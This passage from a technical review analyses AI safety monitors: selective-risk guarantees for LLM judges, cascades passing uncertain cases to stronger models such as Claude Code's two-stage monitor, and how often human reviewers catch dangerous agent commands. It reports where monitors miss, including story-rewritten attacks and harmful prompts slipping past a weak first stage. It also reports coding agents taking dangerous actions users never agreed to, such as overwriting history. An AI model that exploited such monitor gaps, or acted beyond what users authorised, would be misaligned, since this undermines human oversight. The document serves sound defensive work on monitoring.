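|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MT-Bench (comparing chat replies) | Qwen2.5-7B | 1.8% | 24.6% | 55.6% | 80.2% | 99.1% |
| MT-Bench | Llama-3.1-70B | 7.2% | 54.3% | 79.0% | 95.0% | 100% |
| TriviaQA, answers by Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | 21% | 78% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| NQ-Open, answers by Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | 0% | 3% | 8% | 14% | 28% |
| HotpotQA, answers by Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | 0% | 4% | 9% | 14% | 30% |
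| HotpotQA, answers by Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen3-14B | 0% | 7% | 31% | 53% | 76% |

Coverage depends heavily on the task and the judge. Even with an error limit of 20%, Qwen3-4B decided only 14% of cases on the two harder question sets. On Llama-3.1-70B's answers to HotpotQA, none of the four judges decided more than 53% of cases. *SCOPE* also tests judges on PKU-SafeRLHF, which pairs safe replies with harmful ones and so comes closest to a safety monitor's work. With an error limit of 10%, the two judges used there decided 13.9% and 20.0% of the pairs.

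On MT-Bench at the same limit, *SCOPE* reports coverage of 50% to 54% for its three larger judges, against 17% to 20% for the *Trust or Escalate* method. The comparison favors *SCOPE* because it gave the older method a confidence score based on five votes, which can take only three values, whereas *Trust or Escalate* averages probabilities. The older method also provides a stronger guarantee.

Noisy calibration labels reduce coverage sharply. When Badshah and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels at random, Llama-3.1-70B's coverage on MT-Bench fell from 54.8% to 2.2% with selective risk limited to 10%. The flipped labels made correct verdicts look like errors, so few thresholds met the limit. Labelers often disagree about harm, so safety monitors are likely to face a similar problem. A change of task is more dangerous because it can invalidate the guarantee. After calibration on an easier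 benchmark, selective risk on a harder one reached 20.3%, about twice the limit.

### How the search for a threshold can undermine the guarantee

*SCOPE* picks the threshold with the highest coverage at which (errors + 1) / (accepted calibration cases) is within the limit. The proof assumes that the next case will, on average, do as well at this threshold as the calibration cases did, even though the rule chose the threshold because the calibration cases did well there.

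Suppose that a judge is wrong on 11% of cases and its confidence scores are random. Every threshold then has a selective risk of 11%, so none meets a 10% limit. But there is a 31% chance that the ten most confident calibration verdicts are all right, and in that case the rule accepts a threshold, so the theorem's claim that the guarantee holds for every confidence score is false. In the experiments, average selective risk did stay within the limit whenever the calibration and test cases came from the same benchmark, so the experiments support the rule better than the proof does.

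*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* acknowledges a related problem with its own method. Its search covers every pair of thresholds, up to a million pairs with 1,000 calibration cases, but the bound behind the coverage figures above is valid only for a pair chosen in advance. Badshah and colleagues also report coverage with a Bonferroni correction for the search. With Qwen3-8B as both judge and answering model, and a 20% limit, the correction cut coverage from 82% to 5% on NQ-Open and from 74% to 30% on HotpotQA. On the easier TriviaQA, coverage fell only from 100% to 93%.

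They argue that the correction is much too strict because neighboring pairs of thresholds accept nearly the same cases. The uncorrected thresholds also kept average errors within the limit in their tests. Still, a developer who wants to claim a proven guarantee should report the corrected coverage. Listing a small number of threshold pairs before looking at the calibration data would make the correction less strict.

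### When no useful threshold exists

Some limits are out of reach however good the statistical method is. Suppose that a model would be wrong on a share μ of all cases, the limit on selective risk is α, and the model abstains on a share *A*. The abstained cases can contain at most *A* of the errors, and the decided cases at most α(1 − *A*). Together they must account for all of μ, so

*A* ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)

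Kotte uses this floor as a test before any calibration. A model that is wrong on 24% of cases must abstain on at least 15.6% of all cases to meet a 10% limit. On the question set NQ Open, where the models in the study were wrong on 80.4% of cases on average, the floor is 78.2%.

A judge can reach the floor on abstention only if its confidence score ranks errors below correct verdicts almost perfectly. With web search, Qwen3-4B was wrong about 31% of the time when judging Qwen3-8B's answers on HotpotQA. To limit errors to 20% of accepted verdicts, it needed to abstain on at least about 14% of cases, but it abstained on 86%. Most of that gap reflects a poor confidence score. In a separate test on HotpotQA with Qwen3-8B as judge and a 10% limit, training an adapter to predict whether each verdict was right raised the share of cases decided from 4% to 44%.

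At the other extreme, if the score carries no information, selective risk is μ at every threshold, so the only way to meet a limit below μ is to abstain on everything. Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and risk limit (up to 20%), on tasks such as extracting names from text and answering questions. The best of three statistical bounds certified a threshold for only 80 of the combinations.

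### Guarantees for continuous use

A developer who recalculates an ordinary bound every day and acts on the first favorable result has many chances to get that result by luck. Anytime-valid methods remain correct however often the developer checks. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) proposes one for specialist models, such as a hospital's question-answering system, whose outputs an automatic checker can pass or fail.

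For each candidate threshold, the method keeps a running total that behaves like a gambler's wealth and starts at 1. Whenever an output clears the threshold, the method multiplies the total by

1 − *b*(*f* − α)

where *f* is 1 if the output fails the check and 0 if it passes, and *b* is the size of the bet, set before the result comes in. Passes raise the total slightly and failures lower it. If the true failure rate is at or above α, the total cannot grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. A total of 20 therefore gives 95% confidence in a single threshold. With 15 thresholds, each needs a total of at least 300. The system then uses the most permissive threshold that has qualified.

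This flexibility requires more data. At a 5% limit, with 15 thresholds and the paper's rule for sizing bets, a threshold qualifies only after more than 2,000 passes without a failure. A one-off binomial test with a Bonferroni correction for 15 thresholds requires 112. The guarantee on released outputs also allows a margin above α. This margin shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of released outputs, so the guarantee is loose at first.

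The method also needs a check on every output, including those the system withholds. Safety monitors rarely have such a check, because nobody learns whether an allowed action was harmful unless someone examines it.

Where feedback is available, anytime-valid methods can stop a system from relying on a threshold that no longer works. Kotte moved thresholds from one dataset to another in 16 cases where the base error rate exceeded the limit. Fixed thresholds and a common method that adjusts the threshold after each result each broke the limit in 14 of these cases. An anytime-valid monitor certified no threshold in any of the 16, but it released 65% to 97% of outputs on streams where the limit was achievable.

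### What the promise is worth when harm is rare

On the invented monitor's traffic, a monitor that allows every action is wrong on only 0.1% of its verdicts. A guarantee that 99% of its verdicts are right would be true, with full coverage and no escalations, while all 1,000 harmful actions a day go through. The monitor would also pass calibration easily. A random sample of 1,000 actions contains one harmful action on average, and a binomial test of the 1% limit at 95% confidence allows up to four errors.

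A stricter limit does not fix this. A limit of 0.05% would reject this monitor, but it would also reject the original one, whose selective risk is 0.107%.

Separate limits for each verdict are more informative. Among the actions the original monitor allows, 50 of 978,050 are harmful, or 0.005%. An upper limit on this share means little unless it is far below 0.1%, which is what the share would be if the monitor allowed everything. Showing with 95% confidence that the share is at most 0.01% requires a random sample of about 30,000 allowed actions, none of them harmful, but a sample of that size from this monitor would contain 1.5 harmful actions on average. The share would also double if attacks became twice as common, even if the monitor caught the same proportion of them.

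Of the 1,600 actions the monitor blocks each day, 1,000 are harmless, so 62.5% of blocks are wrong. A developer might promise users that at most 10% of blocks will be wrong. By Kotte's formula, the monitor would then have to abstain on at least 58% of the actions it now blocks, or about 933 a day. Escalating them would add less than 5% to the 20,350 daily reviews, but the monitor could abstain on so few only if its score separated harmful from harmless actions almost perfectly.

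A limit on selective risk suits balanced comparisons, such as choosing the better of two answers, where both kinds of error are equally bad. A judge that always picks the first answer is wrong about half the time, so it cannot meet a 10% limit. When harm is rare, developers should instead limit the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, and report the escalation rate alongside them. A limit on the share of blocks that are wrong is also useful where false blocks harm users.

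## Passing uncertain cases to a stronger model

Thresholds determine which cases a monitor escalates, but the whole system's errors also depend on what happens to those cases next. In many cascades, a stronger model that costs more per case judges them before any person does.

### Error rates of a two-stage cascade

In a one-sided screen, the first stage either allows a case or passes it on. Suppose it allows a share *m*₁ of harmful cases and passes on a share *f*₁ of harmless ones. Of the cases it receives, the second stage allows a share *m*₂ of the harmful ones and blocks a share *f*₂ of the harmless ones. A harmful case gets through if either stage allows it, but the system blocks a harmless case only if both stages flag it:

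- system miss rate = *m*₁ + (1 − *m*₁)*m*₂
- system false-alarm rate = *f*₁*f*₂

The miss rate can't fall below *m*₁, however good the second model is, because the second model never receives the harmful cases that the first one missed. It can remove false alarms, but each harmful case it gets wrong is a new miss. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, warn that attackers could exploit this, since a harmful prompt that gets past the weak model never reaches the strong one. On a fixed test set, they found that screening with a weak model before using their strongest classifier sometimes did slightly better than using that classifier alone. They think the weak model removed many harmless cases that the strong one would have flagged.

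In a two-sided band, the first stage also blocks cases itself, so the second stage receives some cases that a single cutoff would have wrongly allowed and some that it would have wrongly blocked. It can correct both kinds of error:

- misses = harmful cases the first stage allows + *m*₂ × harmful cases it escalates
- false alarms = harmless cases the first stage blocks + *f*₂ × harmless cases it escalates

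With a single cutoff and no escalation, the invented monitor allows 300 harmful actions a day and blocks 1,500 harmless ones. With its usual band, it allows 50 harmful actions, blocks 1,000 harmless ones, and escalates 350 harmful and 20,000 harmless ones. Suppose a stronger model then allows 10% of the harmful actions it receives and blocks 2% of the harmless ones. The cascade has 50 + 35 = 85 misses and 1,000 + 400 = 1,400 false alarms, fewer of each than the single cutoff. Even a perfect second model would leave 50 misses and 1,000 false alarms, because the first monitor never escalates those actions.

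The stronger model has to beat the monitor on the escalated cases, which are harder than average. If the single cutoff lies inside the band, the monitor alone would have missed 250 of the 350 harmful actions in these cases and blocked 500 of the 20,000 harmless ones, or 2.5%. A stronger model that wrongly blocks only 0.1% of ordinary traffic could easily block more than 2.5% of these harmless actions, because they already look suspicious. The cascade would then have more false alarms than the monitor alone.

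The developer could also turn the band into a screen by sending the stronger model the 1,600 actions that the monitor now blocks. This would add 8% to its workload. The stronger model could then release the 1,000 of these actions that are harmless, but it might also release some of the 600 harmful ones.

These formulas use each stage's error rates on the cases it actually receives. A developer who knows only how the second model performs on its own must assume that the two stages err independently. *Agentic Security* (2026), a review of AI tools that search for security flaws, gives an example under that assumption. The first stage catches 90% of real flaws and wrongly flags 30% of everything else. The second catches 85% and wrongly flags 10%. If 5% of cases are real flaws, adding the second stage raises the share of flags that are correct from 14% to 57%, but it also raises the miss rate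 from 10% to 23.5%.

A second stage that repeats the first stage's mistakes adds nothing. *Agentic Security* concludes that two prompts to the same model amount to one detector with extra delay, and recommends a second stage that uses a different provider or a different kind of evidence. Claude Code's monitor is a counterexample to that conclusion, at least for false alarms.

### The two stages of Claude Code's monitor

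When Anthropic published its figures in March 2026, both stages ran on the same model and read the same input. They differed only in the final instruction, which told stage one to answer immediately and stage two to reason first. Anthropic reports error rates for stage one and the full system. The last column shows the stage-two error rates that these imply.

| Test | Stage one | Both stages | Stage two, on the actions it receives |
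|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmless actions flagged (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% | 4.7% |
| Dangerous actions allowed (52 real actions) | 6.6% | 17% | 11% |
| Dangerous actions allowed (1,000 synthetic data leaks) | 1.8% | 5.7% | 4.0% |

Stage one sent 93.4% of the real dangerous actions to stage two, and the full system blocked 83%. Stage two blocked 83 / 93.4, or 89%, of the dangerous actions it received and released the other 11%. It also released about 810 of the 850 harmless actions that stage one had flagged, so a second prompt to the same model can correct most of the first prompt's false alarms.

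The figures for real dangerous actions are imprecise because there were only 52 such actions. The 17% is probably 9 of 52, which has a 95% confidence interval from 8% to 30%. The 6.6% may be an average over several runs, since it does not match any whole number of actions (3 of 52 would be 5.8% and 4 would be 7.7%). If stage one missed three or four actions, stage two released five or six of the 48 or 49 it received, and its true release rate could be from about 3.5% to 25%. Estimating a miss rate near 17% to within five percentage points would take about 220 cases. The false-alarm rate of 0.4% is much more precise, with an interval from about 0.3% to 0.5%.

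The choice of cases also makes the results more uncertain. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions where an employee refused the action or the problem came to light afterwards, so the set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also tuned stage one on this set, which probably makes its 6.6% miss rate lower than it would be on new cases.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the prompt, but every fix it found had drawbacks that outweighed its benefits.

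The value of stage two depends on how common harmful actions are. If 1,000 of a million actions are harmful, stage one alone would, at these rates, stop 934 of them and block about 84,900 harmless actions. Adding stage two reduces these numbers to 830 and about 4,000. With the earlier invented costs of 1,000 units for a miss and 5 for a false block, the 104 extra misses cost 104,000 units, but avoiding about 80,900 false blocks saves roughly 405,000. If more than about 0.4% of actions were harmful, the extra misses would outweigh the saving, even before counting the cost of running stage two.

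Anthropic has since strengthened the monitor. It reports that the monitor's miss rate on synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, fell from 12% to 7%. It also reports that, in a separate study, the monitor caught far more dangerous commands than human testers did. These results are for the whole monitor, not for each stage, and the commands differ from the 52 real actions, so the results don't show how much the 17% has changed.

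### What a cascade costs

If the first stage costs *c*₁ per case, the second costs *c*₂, and the first passes on a share *e* of cases, the average cost per case is

*c*₁ + *e* · *c*₂

The first stage can account for most of the compute even when it uses much less per case, because it runs on every case. In an early version of the cascade in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the first classifier used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second, which received about 10% of traffic. If the second uses 1 unit for each exchange it checks, the average across all traffic is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units per exchange, and the first stage accounts for 77% of that.

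Cunningham and colleagues then replaced the first classifier with a probe that uses almost no compute and passed on about 5.5% of traffic. The formula gives an average of 0.055 units of compute, about an eighth of 0.43, which matches the saving they report. They also report using 40 times less compute than an earlier system in which one classifier read every exchange, though part of this saving comes from a more efficient classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the total at roughly 1% extra compute for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0.

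Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, which scores traffic without acting on the results. The system would have refused 0.05% of queries, or about 0.9% of those that reached the second stage. The paper defines the 0.05% rate over all queries, so it includes any correct refusals. Anthropic's summary describes it as the refusal rate on harmless queries. The difference is small if harmful queries are rare.

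Under either definition, the refusal rate does not count harmful exchanges that the cascade misses. A system that never refused anything would have a rate of zero, so 0.05% is evidence that the cascade rarely disturbs ordinary users, but not that it catches harmful exchanges.

### A cascade for Gemini

Google DeepMind described a cascade in January 2026 in which a probe scores prompts and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose language model, judges those that score between two thresholds. Kramár and colleagues compared pairs of thresholds on validation data to find the lowest error at each cost.

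The error rates are weighted averages over nine test sets. Flash alone had an error rate of 2.04%, and the probe alone 2.64%. The cascade had a lower error rate than either while sending about 8% of prompts to Flash, although an appendix gives about 3% for the same setting. Sending more prompts to Flash raised the error rate, because Flash began to overrule correct verdicts from the probe. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger and more expensive model, was a worse second stage than Flash at every level of cost.

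Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at roughly one fiftieth of the cost. That figure probably doesn't describe the 8% setting, because if every prompt cost the same to judge, sending 8% of them to Flash would cost at least 8% as much as sending them all, or about one twelfth. A cascade with one fiftieth of the cost could send at most 2% of prompts to Flash, unless those prompts were much shorter than average.

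The 95% confidence intervals are wide and overlap for most settings, so the ranking of the cascades is uncertain. The probe's interval covers how much its result might change if the researchers trained another 100 versions and picked the best, whereas Flash's interval covers sampling error from a limited number of test prompts.

Kramár and colleagues approximate the cascade's error as an average of the two models' errors, weighted by the share of prompts each one judges. When the cascade escalates 8% of prompts, this gives an error of 2.59%, which is worse than Flash alone. The approximation doesn't account for the cascade's advantage, which comes from having Flash judge the prompts where the probe is most likely to be wrong. The intervals are therefore only a rough guide.

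All the test sets differ from the training data. The researchers trained the probe on short prompts and tested it on some prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They set thresholds using ordinary traffic unrelated to coding, then measured false alarms on coding requests. This is a better test of how the models handle unfamiliar input than testing on data similar to the training set.

However, the weighted error does not describe any real stream of traffic, and it hides large differences between test sets. Flash's miss rate on attacks ranged from 6% to 21%, and the probe's ranged from 2% to 42%. Both did worst on attacks that another model had rewritten as stories.

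### Why uncertainty is a poor guide to escalation

A monitor's uncertainty suggests that its verdict may be wrong, but not that a stronger model would do better. Suppose the monitor and the stronger model are each wrong on 40% of one group of cases, because the requests are ambiguous. On another group, the monitor is wrong on 10% and the stronger model on 1%. If the monitor escalates the cases it is least sure of, it will send the ambiguous group, and the error rate will stay the same. Escalating 100 cases from the other group would remove nine errors.

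McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, use a probe to find conversations in which a language model's answer could have serious consequences, such as those about medical treatment. They score a batch of conversations with the probe, treat the *k*% with scores closest to the median as the most uncertain, and pass those to a second model. They then average the two scores for each conversation passed on. They chose the median over a fixed score of 0.5 because the probe was poorly calibrated.

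Passing cases to a language model helped because the probe was weak on its own. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language model. Combining the probe with a language model usually beat using either one alone. One such cascade matched a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters while passing it only 40% of conversations. No cascade beat the strongest model, but some came close with a fraction of the compute.

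McKenzie and colleagues used test sets with equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes conversations, so the median score falls near the boundary between them. If one case in a thousand were harmful, the median case would be an ordinary harmless one. With *k* at 20%, the probe would send the stronger model the cases between the 40th and 60th percentiles, but not the borderline harmful cases, which would probably be near the top of the ranking. A developer using this method on real traffic should center the band on the score where the monitor's classification changes.

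### Predicting the value of a second opinion

Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, train a second probe to predict where the stronger model, which they call the expert, will help. For each labelled case, they calculate its delegation value:

*v* = expert's probability for the true label − first probe's probability for the true label

A positive value means that the expert's score is closer to the right answer than the probe's. The developer can't calculate this value for a new case because the true label is unknown, so the second probe estimates the value from the monitored model's internal states. The system calls the expert when the estimate is above a threshold.

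In two cases from the paper, the second probe made a better choice about escalation than the uncertainty method. One was a routine note about a wrist scan. The first probe correctly gave it a low score of 0.051, but the expert scored it close to 1, so the delegation value was −0.95. The uncertainty method sent the note to the expert because 0.051 was close to the median score. In the other case, a user asked how to damage someone's car. The first probe classified the request as low-stakes with high confidence, so the uncertainty method kept that verdict. The expert would have corrected it, and the delegation value was close to +1.

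The researchers use Learn-then-Test to find thresholds that are guaranteed, with 90% confidence, to keep the share of cases sent to the expert within a budget. They then choose the one that performed best on separate data. In 500 random splits with a 30% budget, the method exceeded the budget in 3.0% of splits with a strong expert and 4.0% with a weak one. The chosen threshold also lets the system decide on each case as it arrives, whereas the method of McKenzie and colleagues needs a whole batch.

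This guarantee limits cost but doesn't limit errors. Pona and colleagues also test a version that guarantees an accuracy of at least 80% while trying to minimize expert calls. It fell short of 80% in 5.6% of splits, compared with 43.6% for a version that accepted any threshold whose observed accuracy met the target. But in 34% of splits, it found no threshold at which it could guarantee 80% accuracy. An accuracy guarantee, like a limit on selective risk, means little when harm is rare.

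### Results with strong and weak experts

Pona and colleagues compared their method with that of McKenzie and colleagues on four of the same datasets. The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen high-stakes case scores higher than a randomly chosen low-stakes one. The strong expert was Gemma-3-27B, which is much larger than the model whose internal states the probes read. When up to 35% of cases could be passed to the expert, the new method improved AUROC by 4.0 percentage points and accuracy by 2.8.

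Nearly all of this improvement came from choosing better cases to escalate. Using delegation value to fill a fixed quota in each batch, without the calibrated threshold, still produced gains of 3.8 and 2.8 points. The new method also replaces the probe's score with the expert's, while the older one averages the two. When both methods combined scores in the same way, delegation value still performed better at low and moderate budgets.

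The methods divided their calls to the expert differently across datasets. With a 20% budget, the uncertainty method sent 35% of the conversations about software tools, where the expert helped least on average, and only 11% of the general conversations, where it helped most. The new method sent 7.5% of the software tool conversations and 32% of the general ones. Among the general conversations, the few that the uncertainty method chose were slightly more valuable to send, on average, than the larger number that the new method chose. Uncertainty was therefore reasonably good for choosing conversations within that dataset, but poor for deciding how many to send from each dataset.

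The weak expert, Llama-3.2-1B, did worse than the probe when it judged every case, but it did better on some individual cases, which delegation value helped to find. With a 35% budget, the new method beat the uncertainty method by 4.4 points of AUROC and 6.6 points of accuracy. The new method sent no more than about 35% of cases to the expert, even when the budget allowed more. The uncertainty method used all of an 80% budget and performed worse.

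*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) shows that the benefit can also vary by type of error. In a related experiment, the strongest of several models judged whether text was false or unsupported, and sent the cases it was least confident about to the others. For three types of error, accuracy was highest when it sent 20% to 30% of cases, but for another type, sending cases lowered accuracy at every rate tested. A developer who used one escalation rate for all types would lose accuracy on some of them.

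Delegation value is still hard to predict. With the strong expert, the rank correlation between predicted and actual values was only 0.33, where 1 is a perfect ordering. Training the probe that makes these predictions also requires labelled cases that the expert has already scored, and a developer who changes the expert needs new scores. *D²-Monitor* (2026) uses a signal that doesn't require scores from a second model. It monitors diffusion language models, which write by refining a text over many steps, and escalates to a second probe when the first is uncertain at more than a set number of steps. The number of uncertain steps predicted when the first probe would fail, but it doesn't indicate whether the second would do better.

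All four datasets in the comparison had equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes cases, so the gains may not carry over to traffic where harm is rare. An accuracy gain of 2.8 points could come from fewer misses, fewer false alarms or both. Delegation value also weights corrected misses and corrected false alarms equally. A developer who considers a miss 200 times as bad as a false alarm could instead weight errors that way and train the second probe to predict how much an expert call would reduce the weighted error. That probe would need enough harmful training cases to learn from.

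### What to publish for each stage

A developer should publish the same counts for every stage of a cascade. The table gives these counts for the invented monitor and the stronger model described above, which decides every case it receives. In this example, the stronger model costs 100 times as much per case as the monitor.

| | Monitor | Stronger model | Whole system |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful cases received | 1,000 | 350 | 1,000 |
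| Harmless cases received | 999,000 | 20,000 | 999,000 |
| Cases decided | 979,650 | 20,350 | 1,000,000 |
| Cases passed on | 20,350 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful cases allowed | 50 | 35 | 85 |
| Harmless cases blocked | 1,000 | 400 | 1,400 |
| Miss rate | 5% | 10% | 8.5% |
| False-alarm rate | 0.10% | 2% | 0.14% |
| Average cost per case | 1 unit | 100 units | 3.04 units |
| Average delay | 0.1 s | 2 s | 0.14 s |

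The developer should calculate each stage's error rates on the cases that stage received. The stronger model then looks worse than the monitor, with twice the miss rate and 20 times the false-alarm rate, because it receives only the hard cases. A fair comparison requires both models' decisions on the same cases, so the developer should also report how the monitor would have decided the escalated cases with a single cutoff. In this example, the monitor would have missed 250 harmful actions in those cases, while the stronger model missed 35.

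Developers can check whether the system escalates the right cases by running the stronger model on a random sample of the cases that the monitor decided itself. If the two models often disagree on that sample and labels show that the stronger one is usually right, the developer should change the escalation rule before paying for a better model.

The developer should also state how the system combines the two models' scores. In the final version of *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the probe's score still counts after escalation, with a weight of 0.55 to the second classifier's 0.45. The second stage's error rates therefore depend on both models' scores, and replacing only the probe could change them.

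Reports should give the delay for escalated cases separately. In the table, the monitor escalates only about 2% of cases, so the average delay is 0.14 seconds and at least 95% of cases take 0.1 seconds. Neither figure shows that an escalated action takes 2.1 seconds. An agent that takes many actions in a row will face this delay repeatedly. In Claude Code, stage one flags 8.5% of the harmless actions it checks, so a task with 100 such actions would wait for stage two eight or nine times on average.

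## Passing uncertain cases to human reviewers

A stronger model can settle some escalated cases, but many systems send them straight to a person. The harm that the whole system stops then depends on how often that person recognizes it. System recall is the share of harmful cases that either the monitor or a reviewer stops:

system recall = (harmful cases the monitor blocks + *r* × harmful cases it escalates) / all harmful cases

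*r* is the reviewers' catch rate, the share of escalated harmful cases that they block. The hypothetical monitor blocks 600 of 1,000 harmful actions a day and escalates 350.

| Reviewers' catch rate | Escalated harmful actions stopped | System recall |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 350 | 95.0% |
| 90% | 315 | 91.5% |
| 50% | 175 | 77.5% |
| 28.6% | 100 | 70.0% |
| 13.6% | 48 | 64.8% |

Every row uses the same monitor. With a single cutoff and no reviewers, it would block 700 harmful actions, including 100 of the 350 uncertain ones. Reviewers therefore lower the system's recall if they catch fewer than 28.6% of those 350. The catch rate in the last row comes from a study of real people, described below.

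Reviewers also judge the 20,000 harmless actions in the queue. Each one they block is a false alarm, so a report should also include the system's false-alarm rate.

The same calculation applies to social media companies. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) defines the recall of a moderation system as the number of violating posts acted on, divided by all violating posts on the platform. Most companies published only the numerator, so a rise in takedowns could mean more hate speech, stricter rules or better detection.

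### Scoring the monitor and reviewers together

Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, proposed metrics for a system whose moderators can review only a fixed share α of comments. Oracle-model collaborative accuracy is the accuracy of model and moderators combined, assuming that the moderators are always right. Review efficiency is the share of reviewed comments that the model would have gotten wrong. The two are related:

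collaborative accuracy = model accuracy + α × review efficiency

With a single cutoff, the invented monitor has an accuracy of 99.82%. It would have been wrong on 750 of the 20,350 actions it escalates, so review efficiency is 3.7% and collaborative accuracy is 99.895%. The remaining 1,050 errors are all the monitor's own, so collaborative accuracy here equals one minus generalized risk.

Models that call nearly everything harmless get misleadingly high accuracy, so Kivlichan and colleagues prefer a version of the metric based on AUC, the area under the curve of recall against the false-alarm rate. They send the same comments to the moderator at every cutoff, correct the model's errors on them, and calculate the area from the corrected results.

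They used these metrics to compare two ways of filling the quota. One sends moderators the comments with the highest toxicity scores, a common practice. The other sends the comments the model is least certain about, those with scores closest to 0.5. They trained models on Wikipedia discussions and tested them on other Wikipedia comments and on comments from news sites. Escalating by uncertainty gave a higher collaborative AUC at quotas from 0.1% to 20%. On Wikipedia, changing the review strategy helped more than any change of model.

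At large quotas, escalating by toxicity score overtook escalating by uncertainty on review efficiency, and it did so at a smaller quota on the news comments, where toxicity was rarer. A toxicity ranking starts with comments the model would have removed anyway, so moderators can only reverse false alarms until the quota is large enough to include comments scored below the model's cutoff. A developer worried mainly about misses therefore has little reason to use it, unless the system lets only people remove content. In that case, Kivlichan and colleagues suggest escalating a mix of highly toxic and highly uncertain comments.

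Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, tried to predict errors more directly by training a second model to estimate whether a language model's moderation verdict is right. The second model's inputs include the probabilities of the possible answers, the language model's stated confidence, and its stated reason for any uncertainty (missing evidence or an unclear policy). The reason helps with routing because a senior reviewer can judge a case with little evidence, while a gap in the policy requires a new rule.

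On a public set of moderation examples, this method cut escalations for GPT-4o-mini from 37% of items to 16%, and the reported cost from $132 to $38. Gains on a set of multilingual videos were less consistent. The $38 understates the total cost of reviews and mistakes, because the formula doesn't charge for errors caught and also subtracts their value. At the paper's cost ratio, the 148 reviews alone would cost about $89, and the remaining errors would bring the total to roughly $127, the same as trusting the model on every item. By the same calculation, the older method costs about $229, so the new one is still much better at choosing what to escalate.

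Bachar and colleagues also count every escalated error as caught. In *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025) go further and treat the reviewer's answer as correct when they update their thresholds, so a reviewer's mistake would also affect later escalations.

Replacing the perfect reviewer with a real one changes the formula:

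collaborative accuracy = model accuracy + α × (review efficiency − reviewers' error rate)

Reviewers of the invented monitor's queue improve collaborative accuracy only if they are wrong on fewer than 3.7% of the escalated cases. A reviewer who approves everything is wrong on just 350 of 20,350 cases, or 1.7%, and so would raise accuracy from 99.82% to 99.86% while lowering recall from 70% to 60%. When harm is rare, collaborative accuracy can therefore improve even if the reviewer approves every case without examining it.

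### How often people catch a dangerous command

In August 2026, Anthropic published the largest direct test of human approval for coding agents. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 testers to work with Claude Code in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which never ran.

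Testers blocked 13.6% of the commands, and Claude Code's classifier blocked 89% of the same ones. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to calculate every cell of a table comparing their decisions.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

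Testers caught 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5.2% of those it allowed. Having them check every command the classifier allowed would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943. The testers and the classifier tended to miss the same commands, so reviewers' catch rate on all harmful cases may overstate how many they catch among the cases a monitor finds hard.

The testers' block rate also fell, from about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Some of the drop could be because the testers who got through 50 prompts differed from the rest.

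The sample puts the overall catch rate between about 12% and 16%, but the study has more important limits. Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result when it made that product the default. The testers had no codebase of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful. Anthropic also gives no false-alarm rate for either side, and either could easily reach a high catch rate by blocking more.

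Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users choose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and the comparison excludes unflagged sessions.

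### Approval prompts and dedicated review

A developer answering a permission prompt is in the middle of other work and wants the agent to finish, whereas a dedicated reviewer is paid to judge cases and can have the training, time and tools to investigate them. The 13.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate of what a professional review team would catch, but a much better guide for products that escalate to their own users.

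People do object when a decision seems worth their attention. Anthropic found that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. This may be because the plans are worse than the commands, but a plan also explains what the agent intends to do.

Many approval prompts explain very little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt didn't give them enough information to judge the request. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine but authorizes whatever code the script contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which looks at how software practitioners make these decisions, adds that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than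 growing trust.

Dedicated reviewers would also have one of these problems if their screen showed only one action at a time. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* describes how each step can be acceptable on its own while the sequence does something the user prohibited. A full log helps only if reviewers are willing to reconstruct what happened.

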